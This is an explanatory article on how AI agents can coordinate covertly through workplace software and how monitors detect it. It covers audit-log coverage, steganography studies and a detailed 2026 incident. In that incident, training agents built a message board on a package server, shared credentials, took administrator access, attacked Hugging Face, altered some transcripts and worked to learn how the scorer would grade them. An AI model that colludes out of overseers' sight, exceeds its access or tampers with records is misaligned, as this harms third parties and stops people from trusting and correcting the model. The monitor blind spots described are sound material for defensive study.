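# Detecting covert coordination by AI agents through ordinary software-as-a-service tools

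## What covert coordination through work software is

Covert coordination through work software occurs when AI agents use ordinary business tools to exchange information or align their actions without the approval or knowledge of the people responsible for those agents. These tools include calendars, shared documents, ticket systems and code repositories. They let people leave information for one another, and an agent with an account can use them the same way. The subject draws on two older fields, steganography (hiding messages inside innocent-looking content) and the detection of malware that sends its traffic through services the victim already trusts.

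An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools in a loop. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) gives nearly the same definition. Each request the model makes to software, such as opening a file or creating an event, is a tool call. Most of the software is software as a service (SaaS), meaning that a provider runs it and customers use it over the internet, so the provider also keeps the records of who did what. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to such services, the model picks which tools to call. The standard recommends that a human be able to refuse any call, but it does not require a particular way of arranging this.

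### The traces of one office task

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its invoicing program. The agent reads the Jira ticket that describes the fault, looks in Google Calendar for an hour when the team is free to review the fix, edits the team's invoicing document in Google Docs, and commits the corrected code, saving it to the shared GitHub repository with a short message.

When an agent reaches Jira through the connection server provided by Atlassian, which makes Jira, every tool call adds an entry to the customer's audit log, even if the agent only reads a ticket. The entry includes the name of the tool, the action and the user, and administrators can read it in their console. If the agent signs in with an API token (a key that lets a program in without a personal login), the entry can name a service account instead of a person, and several people's agents may then appear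 under one name.

Changing a ticket also leaves a trace in the ticket's own history, where the opposite confusion can arise because an agent's edit can look like a person's. *When a Rovo agent updates a Jira issue*, a request on Atlassian's issue tracker, reports that when the company's agent, Rovo, changes a ticket, the history names the person who invoked it and doesn't mark the edit as an agent's. More people can see this history than can see the audit log. An Atlassian employee wrote on the company's user forum, Atlassian Community (2026), that Jira's cloud version has no built-in way to hide the history from particular users.

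Google's *Calendar log events* describes a log that mainly records changes, such as a new event title, an added guest or an edited description. An agent that only looks for a free hour changes nothing, so it may leave very little trace. Once it books the review, an entry appears, usually within half an hour. The entry includes the account, the event's title and the application, with fields for whether an AI agent acted and whether a user approved the action. Administrators with the right privilege can search these entries. Colleagues see the event itself in as much detail as the calendar's sharing settings allow, which for some is only a block of busy time.

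Everyone who can open the document can read the agent's edit, but fewer people can trace it. According to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, only people with permission to edit can open the version history, which shows who changed what. Google sometimes merges revisions, and the file's owner can permanently delete old versions unless someone has named them. Administrators have a separate log for Drive, Google's file store. When an app reads a file through Google's programming interface, the log records "Item content accessed" rather than a view or a download, so a search for views alone would miss an agent that reads files this way. The attributes listed in Google's *Drive log events* include the account, the time, the app and the document's title, but not its text. An administrator can learn from the log that an agent edited the file at 10:14, but must open the file to see what it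 wrote.

The commit has the clearest attribution of the four, at least if the agent is GitHub's Copilot. Copilot appears as the author, and the person who set the task appears as co-author. The commit message also links to the full log of the agent's session, a feature that GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced in March. Anyone who can read the repository can read the commit message. Enterprise account owners can also filter the audit log for Copilot's actions over the past 180 days, and GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists a field that links each action to a session.

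Much of this is of little use unless the agent has its own identity. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) criticises the common shortcut of giving an agent a person's login, which makes the agent's actions indistinguishable from that person's in later logs.

### Approved teams use the same channels

Agents that read each other's tickets and commits are often doing what their operators want. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run) over nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents had no chat channel and no manager. An agent claimed a job by putting a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same job, the version-control software Git forced the second to choose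 another. When it finished, the agent merged in the others' changes, added its own and removed the file. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a running document of approaches that had failed. Anyone who reads the repository's history can follow all of this.

Other systems use a wider range of workplace tools. *Agensh* (2026), which scales to 1,024 agents, combines a Git workspace with a task channel, direct messages and short shared notes that record facts, failed attempts and which tasks agents have claimed. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), a manager agent assigns tasks through a shared board. The simulated staff in *OfficeTown* (2026) have chat, email and a calendar server. *The Agent Board* (2026) proposes a task board for coordination between agents that cannot share a machine, including outside agents.

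Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. An ant leaves a scent on its path, and later ants respond to the scent without meeting the first ant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the word to agents that build on shared documents, repositories, annotations and task queues. So one agent acting on what another wrote is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing. Coordination is covert when the people responsible have not approved it and do not see it, and an activity log does not record whether they have approved it or seen it.

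### Four cases that can look alike

Agents may leave readable notes where nobody looks. About 1,200 OpenAI agents did this on a package server (a store of software components) in July 2026. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents may not intend to hide such notes, which go unseen because nobody thinks to look for messages there.

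Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, isolated the mechanism in a small experiment. They gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and had all four share one store for labelled notes, which the prompt presented as part of each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents held complementary halves of a single calculation, and no prompt mentioned other agents. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-6-astra read each other's entries in all 50 runs, while those running Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did. In a follow-up, each gpt-6-astra agent had a private store with an identical interface, and the number of runs in which both agents with half the calculation reached the right answer fell from 49 of 50 to none. Deleting the prompt clause that told agents to check the workspace again before submitting reduced the number of runs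 in which agents read each other's entries from 50 to 1.

Not all of this can be called deliberate communication, because the experiment did not measure whether an agent wrote its entry for another agent, and some of what it counted was accidental. When a second researcher rebuilt the set-up with new wording, a small model seemed to coordinate in 17 of 50 runs, but in most of these two agents had happened to pick the same label and one had overwritten the other's note. When Abrahamsson and colleagues counted only notes under labels that the agent reading them had never used, 2 runs remained.

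An agent that hides a message inside normal content means to conceal it, or at least behaves as if it did. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, define collusion as coordination that deviates from the rules the system's designer intended, and secret collusion as collusion through hidden channels that look innocuous. The innocent content that carries the message is called the cover. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) gives the example of a procurement platform where agents from competing suppliers submit bids. Some of these agents could rig the auction even though each one looks legitimate on its own.

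Motwani and colleagues also show why this could happen without any wish to deceive. They split an agent's objective J into its main goal g and the conditions h on how it may pursue that goal, so that J = g + h. If collusion raises g by the same amount whether it is open or secret, and h falls only when overseers catch the agents colluding, then J is highest under secret collusion, which brings the gain without the penalty. The paper also ranks honest behaviour above open collusion, which requires the further assumption that the penalty outweighs the gain, but secret collusion ranks highest either way. Training on such an objective could therefore push a model towards hidden messages even if the model has nothing we would call a motive.

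An agent can also leak data because an outsider has tricked it. The outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a shared document or a calendar invitation, and the model mistakes them for part of its task. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent then copies private information to a place the outsider can reach. The outsider wants secrecy, but the agent need not be hiding anything and may describe the transfer openly in its written reasoning. Often only one agent takes part, so this is hardly coordination, but the log entry can look the same as in the other cases.

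Malware can communicate covertly through work software without a language model. An attacker who has broken into a company's computers must send instructions to the malicious program and get results back, over what defenders call a command-and-control channel. If the channel runs through a calendar or file store that the company already uses, the traffic mixes with everyone else's. The general term for using the victim's own trusted software and services this way is living off the land. The attacker means to hide, but sometimes does so only by mixing in with other activity, so a person who opened the right calendar event might see at once that something was wrong with it.

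### What a monitor can inspect

A monitor is a person, program or model that inspects what agents do and raises alerts. The activity log, the service's own record of who did what to which object and when, is usually the easiest material for a monitor to get. Logs cover both people and agents, but they mostly leave out what anyone wrote. A monitor has to read the content for that, such as the event description, the paragraph or the commit message. Logs and content partly overlap. Google's calendar log includes event titles and some of the new values from changes, and GitHub can stream the body of each Copilot request and response, up to a size limit, to some enterprise customers.

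A monitor with access to the model can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, or measure the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A company that rents an agent over the internet normally cannot inspect activations, because they exist only where the model runs, and it may not receive the full chain of thought either. METR's investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning because OpenAI, which ran the agents, gave them access.

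Researchers make different assumptions about what a monitor can see, and their results are hard to compare unless those assumptions are known. Motwani and colleagues distinguish a monitor that can read every channel between agents from one that can also see each agent's internal state and simulate what the agent would do. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* assumes the more limited monitor, which has messages, tool calls and timing, and often not all of those. It also distinguishes anomaly detection, which flags any unusual behaviour, from steganalysis, which tests for a hidden message and assumes an opponent who is trying to look normal. Steganalysis would find nothing if agents' incentives led them to coordinate without any message. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) separates this case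 from both open collusion and collusion by covert code.

### How to score a detector

Suppose a monitor gives each of nine shared documents a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The four that contain hidden messages score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five clean ones score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. If the monitor flags every document that scores 5 or above, it catches three of the four with hidden messages, a detection rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five clean documents, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 8 eliminates the false positives but lowers the detection rate to 50%. With the threshold at 3, the monitor catches all four documents with hidden messages but also flags two of the five clean ones.

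Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on it. The AUROC is the chance that a random guilty case scores higher than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has four guilty and five innocent documents, which make 20 pairs. The guilty documents that score 9 and 8 are each higher than all five innocent ones, the one that scores 6 is higher than four of them, and the one that scores 3 is higher than three. The guilty document therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

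*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports almost that figure for a monitor that uses agents' internal states to look for collusion in an auction. Its mean AUROC was 0.993 when the bidders all ran on the same kind of model and 0.854 when they ran on different kinds, so with mixed bidders it put about one pair in seven in the wrong order. The number of false alerts in practice also depends on the threshold the operator picks and on the base rate, the share of cases that are covert coordination, which is presumably very low in an ordinary office.

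## The 2026 case: agents that used a package server as a message board

In May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving each other notes on a server that stored software packages, although the company meant them to work alone. In July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The messages were readable text. Between late May and 19 July, people or security tools at OpenAI noticed some part of the activity four times, but only the fourth detection ended it.

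Most of the evidence comes from two documents dated 26 August 2026. One is a technical report in which OpenAI reconstructs its own incident. The other is an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

### The store and the first notes

The store ran on JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI hosted its own copy inside its research network instead of using JFrog's cloud service, so strictly speaking this was not a misuse of SaaS. But the store shared the relevant feature of a calendar or ticket system, where many users read and write the same records.

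OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. Some tasks need extra software, and Artifactory, a package server, let agents install it without contacting public package sites. Many workloads shared a credential that let them write to the server as well as read from it, so the agents could start a message board without exploiting a security flaw.

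According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April. The first note meant for other agents followed on 12 May. An agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and wrote: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" A day later, other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own.

When OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from training, it found a common pattern. One agent would leave a note as a memory aid or to test some system, and another would find it, infer that other agents were present and try to collaborate. Abrahamsson and colleagues produced something similar on a small scale with a shared store of labelled notes. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of approved teamwork training, in which agents get a collaboration tool and do better by using it. In one training run,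 the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level while more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply, so a monitor that only counted messages would have missed the change.

### The sighting in late May

Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Agents had just found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using information on the board. OpenAI does not name the team or explain what it concluded. The company's two accounts differ slightly on how much weight the sighting deserved. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter summary of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes "should have".

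Training continued, and by 17 June agents were holding two-way exchanges on a second copy of the store. Because of the delay, the internal research model that later drove the attack was trained during these weeks in an environment that contained a message board and a route to the internet. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

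### The port-sweep alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries one network port after another to see which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also recognised that agents in the test were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

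OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. A test of hacking skill presumably produces some port sweeps, and the responders may have assumed this one was a by-product. The detection had still worked, since somebody at the company had a correct description of the board 22 days before the alert that ended it.

The responders do not seem to have known that agents had obtained administrator access to the store the day before. OpenAI reports finding evidence of this access only on 5 July. In the meantime, the agents used the board to share commands, results and credentials.

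### The outage of 5 July

The agents' traffic grew so heavy that the store stopped working late on 4 July. After an alert the next day, incident responders found a user account, repositories and add-on programs that nobody had authorised. They concluded, correctly, that the server had been broken into at administrator level. They took it offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they also blocked the route the agents had used, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July on a rebuilt store.

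The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed or realize that the agents' messages were significant. Colleagues had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI does not say whether anyone read the preserved copy before the tests resumed.

On 8 July, less than three days after the rebuilt store came online, agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names instead of files. The responders' repairs had addressed a break-in, but the message board had never depended on one. The agents needed only a place where some could write and others could read, and the rebuilt store still provided that, even to agents that had not signed in.

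### What a reader of the board would have found

METR traced the main July board to a single agent, which had noticed that it could create folders in the store and spent some hours looking for a way to use this on its task. Seven hours after the discovery, it had concluded the task was impossible. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the same store, and late on 8 July it posted a request for ideas. In response, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours. Another group had set up a smaller board about five hours before the main one. The main board's founder did not know about it, so agents had come up with the idea independently at least twice in a day.

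The messages were in English, heavily abbreviated, and usually named the sender and often the addressee. Of the roughly 63,000 that METR sorted by content, about 59% shared information or ideas, 30% asked for something and 11% reported results. As the board grew, agents added personal mailboxes and rules for claiming, pausing or vetoing work. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. The signatures let readers check who wrote a message but did not hide its contents.

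One agent called the store "a covert mailbox among agents" in its chain of thought, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning in its searches about how to avoid being noticed by people. Agents did, however, often reason about getting past automated checks.

The messages were readable, but the board was hard to follow. Agents also posted about 6,000 files, which they cut into pieces to fit the store, and these pieces made up most of the board's 1.2 million entries. METR could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified, and its investigators found many of the messages hard to interpret without the surrounding context.

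The part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. METR examined a sample of the 18.8 million that were not messages and judged that over 90% related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks, while fewer than 5% looked like ordinary package use. The low base rate that makes detection difficult in an office was therefore hardly a problem here. A reviewer who opened this part of the store would have seen at once that something was wrong, even without understanding what.

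METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human or considered it. It found none that tried and between three and six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others saw no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead. A few agents declined to take part in the attack, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% joined.

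### The identity alert of 19 July

Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual requests about accounts and permissions from roles belonging to the research copy of Artifactory. At first nothing pointed to Hugging Face. Responders linked the requests to ExploitGym and began to stop the active runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, according to OpenAI's event table, agents read 956 secrets from a protected credential store. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster.

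The connection emerged on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had left on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

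The three automated alerts responded to a port sweep, a crashed server and odd account activity. None of them came from reading the messages, which had been there since May. All three depended on agents breaking into systems or overloading them, so a smaller board whose users only swapped answers might have set off none of them. The alert that ended the incident came six days after the attack on Hugging Face was over, and only because agents had by then turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

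### Why the agents went to the board

Agents used the shared credential to start the first board in May. OpenAI had withdrawn it before the July board, which agents wrote to without signing in. Agents did not have individual accounts in either case, and METR matched the July messages to their writers by searching the agents' transcripts. METR also notes that Artifactory does not isolate its users from each other. Agents could see what others were installing before anyone had posted a message, and some realised this way that other agents were there.

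Agents turned to the board mostly because they were failing at their tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible, though not necessarily all. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

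OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Some ran for days, which gave stuck agents time to explore their environment. Agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board. OpenAI interprets this as persistence that turned into rule-breaking. Part of the effect may be exposure, since agents that run longer have more chances to find the board. The published comparison does not separate these two explanations.

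Agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours by an illegitimate route, but they kept working because they mistakenly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this. According to OpenAI, none of the later work improved the score.

The tests also ran without protections that OpenAI used elsewhere. Its chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that its commercial models receive. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the set-up it uses for ChatGPT and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, but it gives no matching figure for how often agents would still leave each other notes.

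### Where the two investigations differ

OpenAI and METR agree on the outline of events but differ somewhat on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that were trying to steal solutions. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already had an answer and feared the scorer would reject it. METR had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and considers the two motives often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's shorter summary is closer to METR's view because it also describes agents that already had the right answer but continued in order to learn about the scorer.

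METR's and OpenAI's statements about the records matter more for detection. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always in what looked like small tests, and it could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received. Neither document settles this, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. When transcripts are used as evidence, the cautious assumption is that an agent with enough access to its own machine may be able to alter parts of them.

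OpenAI is the only source for the account of the missed signals. METR's agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the events in training, the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident, so no outsider has published a check of what the team saw in May, why the run continued on 27 June, or who knew what on 5 July.

### Limits of the outside investigation, and its critics

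Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their text. It also limited them to thirty verbatim quotations from chains of thought, down from over a hundred in the private version. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly to keep AI companies willing to invite investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

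On the first two visits, the investigators had at most 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check by OpenAI indicated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR then drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent behind each. It found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases, and a likely or certain author in six more. Coverage of the main board in those July days was therefore good by the end, but it depended on OpenAI agreeing to a third visit.

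METR's heavy use of AI for the analysis is a more awkward limitation. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. An early search for deception missed the altered records. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents were lying but says it might not have noticed if they were.

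Critics have mostly targeted OpenAI. On the discussion forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" of access. They wanted a neutral body to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require this for severe incidents if companies do not volunteer. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, on the same forum, complains that OpenAI's report includes almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from its employees. The lack of employees' reasoning is especially important here because people made the decision of 27 June, and a defender who wants to avoid repeating it would need to know what the on-call staff were thinking.

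### What OpenAI has changed since

After the July alert, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model. In August it began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

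OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alerts. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. Under such a rule, staff would have had to escalate the message board even without a break-in. Neither of the August documents gives a false positive rate for the new alerts, so it is hard to judge how much legitimate work the 30-minute rule would interrupt.

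In a separate failure within a month, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September, and OpenAI paused training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The mechanism that should have stopped the model did not work. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its draft guidelines cover incident investigation as well as technical safeguards.

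OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company built to stop models faster. The system tracks work across OpenAI's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI also designed it to halt output if the system itself fails. This would have helped on 19 July, when more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, although part of that time was spent working out what the alert meant. It would have made no difference on 27 June, because nobody decided to intervene.

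With this incident in mind, OpenAI has also rebuilt the training environment to work offline and has set its strongest models to attack the barriers. These models still found ways for separate agents to reach each other. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, lists "Communicating across isolated tasks" among their findings, along with escapes from virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

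The most recent account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. One of the research safeguards automatically ends a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A safeguard like this could have stopped the job on 26 May, when agents first got out through the package store, but by then they had been leaving each other notes for two weeks.

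## What tests show language models can hide from a reader

OpenAI's agents wrote their notes in abbreviated English, so anyone who opened the right folders could have read most of them. Reading agents' notes would protect a company much less if the agents could hide messages in text that looks like ordinary work. Several research groups have tested whether language models can do this, and their results depend heavily on what made the models try. Asking a model to hide something tests only whether it can, so to learn whether it would do so unasked, researchers have to give it a goal that hiding would serve, or let agents interact and watch them.

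### The first tests

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the skills needed for hidden communication. In the test closest to the real problem, a sender had to get a message to a receiver while an overseer read their exchange. GPT-4 agents succeeded about 26% of the time, clearly more often than the older models. A sender and receiver also need to use the same hiding scheme. When two copies of GPT-4 had to choose one without communicating, they picked the same simple scheme about 56% of the time, but the same complex one only about 16%.

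Another of their experiments came closer to testing willingness. GPT-4 played an investment adviser that held inside information about a company. It had been told several times not to share the information and that an overseer was checking its answers. It refused to reveal anything until it and the user had some shared knowledge that the overseer supposedly lacked, and then it passed on the information in disguised form. GPT-4 broke a rule when it seemed to be unobserved, but the experimenters had supplied the means of hiding the information, so it did not have to find one itself.

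*Emergence of Steganography Between Large Language Models*, from the same year, tested models without suggesting that they hide anything. One model summarised job applicants' cover letters for a second model, which made the decisions. The first model also had sensitive information that had historically correlated with good candidates, but the rules barred it from passing this on. The researchers trained the models only to screen better, either through rewards shown in their prompts or by changing their internal parameters. Hidden communication emerged because it helped the models earn reward, as Motwani and colleagues had predicted in theory. However, the researchers designed the task so that the forbidden information was useful, and a model summarising letters in a real office may have much less to gain.

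Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 could not manage advanced techniques, and that monitoring and standard security were probably enough to contain the risk. They also warned that models' abilities had risen quickly with GPT-4. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so their conclusions need to be tested on newer models.

### Requested hiding with newer models

Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model an everyday request, such as one for travel advice, a short private message, and a rule for hiding the message in the answer. The same model then tried to recover the message from the answer, given the request and the rule. Each model wrote 2,400 answers. Gemini recovered the message from 89% of its own answers, Claude from 59% and GPT from 53%.

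These rates are high, but the researchers told the models to hide messages and supplied the rule, so sender and receiver did not have to agree on anything. The rates also measure only whether the receiver got the message, and a monitor might have noticed something odd in many of the same texts. They therefore cannot be compared with GPT-4's 26%, which required getting past an overseer. All three are smaller, cheaper models whose developers also sell stronger ones, which may do better.

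Whether the receiver recovers a hidden message is an imperfect measure even of models' ability to pass one. Earlier tests, including one by Zolkowski and colleagues in 2025, counted a transmission as failed if the receiver could not reconstruct the message. Tailor and colleagues checked the texts separately with a program and found 168 that contained a message the receiver had missed. A correct answer can also be misleading. The researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, and Gemini still gave the original message in 44 cases and the new one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. This shows that Gemini was reading the texts, but it probably also corrected small oddities to produce a more likely phrase.

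The more worrying result for a defender is that in 706 texts, 675 of them Gemini's, the checking program could reconstruct the message from a pattern the instructions had not specified. The researchers identified these patterns only after looking through the models' texts. Their original checks found a message in 42.8% of Gemini's texts, and the expanded checks found one in 71.0% of the same texts. The extra matches are unlikely to be coincidences, because the added checks found nothing in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages.

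The checking program also had the original message to compare against, which a monitor in an office would not. Even so, 946 of the 4,821 successful recoveries remained unexplained, because the message was not in plain view and none of the checks could reconstruct it. The receiver may have guessed some of these messages. Others may have been hidden in patterns that nobody has identified, and a clean result from this kind of checker is little evidence that patterns outside its list are absent.

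Models also differed in which hidden messages they could read. On one set of 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one, although all three had the rule. A company that uses one developer's model to monitor another's agents may therefore miss messages that the agents can read.

Outside a test, nobody gives agents a rule for hiding messages, so they have to agree on one themselves. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that agents need less expertise to communicate covertly when they have access to tools, but that agents working independently seldom arrive at exactly the same scheme.

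### Coordination through numbers

Agents might also coordinate without any innocent-looking text. In January 2026, *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues) reported an experiment in which pairs of GPT-4o agents played four standard games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Some pairs could talk in English, some could not communicate, and others had to send each other ten numbers per round. Those sending numbers were told to use them to communicate, but the numbers had no agreed meaning. For comparison, some agents produced numbers without being given a purpose for them, and some pairs received random numbers from a separate program.

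The researchers then used Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), to measure how evenly the agents used the available numbers. Here p(x) is the share of messages that consist of the number x. They divided the entropy by its largest possible value, so that 1 means every number is equally common and 0 means the agents always send the same one. Clear structure appeared only when agents were instructed to communicate. In single-round games with ordinary decimal numbers, entropy was between 0.39 and 0.54 with that instruction. It was about 0.96 when agents produced numbers for no stated purpose and about 0.98 for the random program.

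A pattern in what agents send is weaker evidence of a message than it may seem. In the repeated version of one game, a single number made up 83% of what the agents sent, and a channel that nearly always carries the same symbol can convey very little. Many of the numbers they sent most often were also values from the game's payoff table, so the agents may have been repeating what they had read there.

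Communicating in numbers had little effect on how the agents played. Buscemi and colleagues measured how closely the rise and fall of cooperation over ten rounds matched the pattern in pairs that could speak English. The correlation was 0.486 for agents using decimal numbers, 0.381 for agents using hexadecimal (base 16), and 0.435 for agents that could not send messages. Most of the similarity therefore seems to come from the games' incentives rather than the agents' messages.

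The researchers told the agents to communicate but did not tell them to hide it, and no monitor was present. They call this covert communication because the numbers have no obvious meaning to a person. They chose GPT-4o partly because it plays such games consistently, whereas Claude and Mistral models had behaved erratically in preliminary runs. Other models might give different results.

### Slang among the Emergence agents

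In September 2026, newspapers reported that AI agents left to themselves had begun to write in ways people could not follow. The finding came from Emergence, an AI company in New York. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes the experiment and the Guardian's report on it. Emergence put 80 agents with jobs, money, votes and reputations into eight simulated towns for 16 days. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed several.

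In the first days, human reviewers could not follow roughly 55% of the messages from Gemini agents, about 50% from OpenAI's, over 40% from Claude and about 20% from DeepSeek. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents stayed mostly readable. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) gives a slightly lower maximum of half. In September Emergence had not yet released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check how the reviewers decided which messages were unreadable.

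Many of the phrases make sense once a reader knows the agents' vocabulary. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026), a Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the paper had become more accurate after each of three reviews. Mistral agents warned each other more than 5,000 times that "the ledger remembers", meaning that others would judge them by their past behaviour. Mistral's messages were among the easier ones to read, so a group can evidently use a lot of slang and still be understood. SmarterArticles calls this kind of language compression rather than a cipher, because a reader can work out the parts and put them together.

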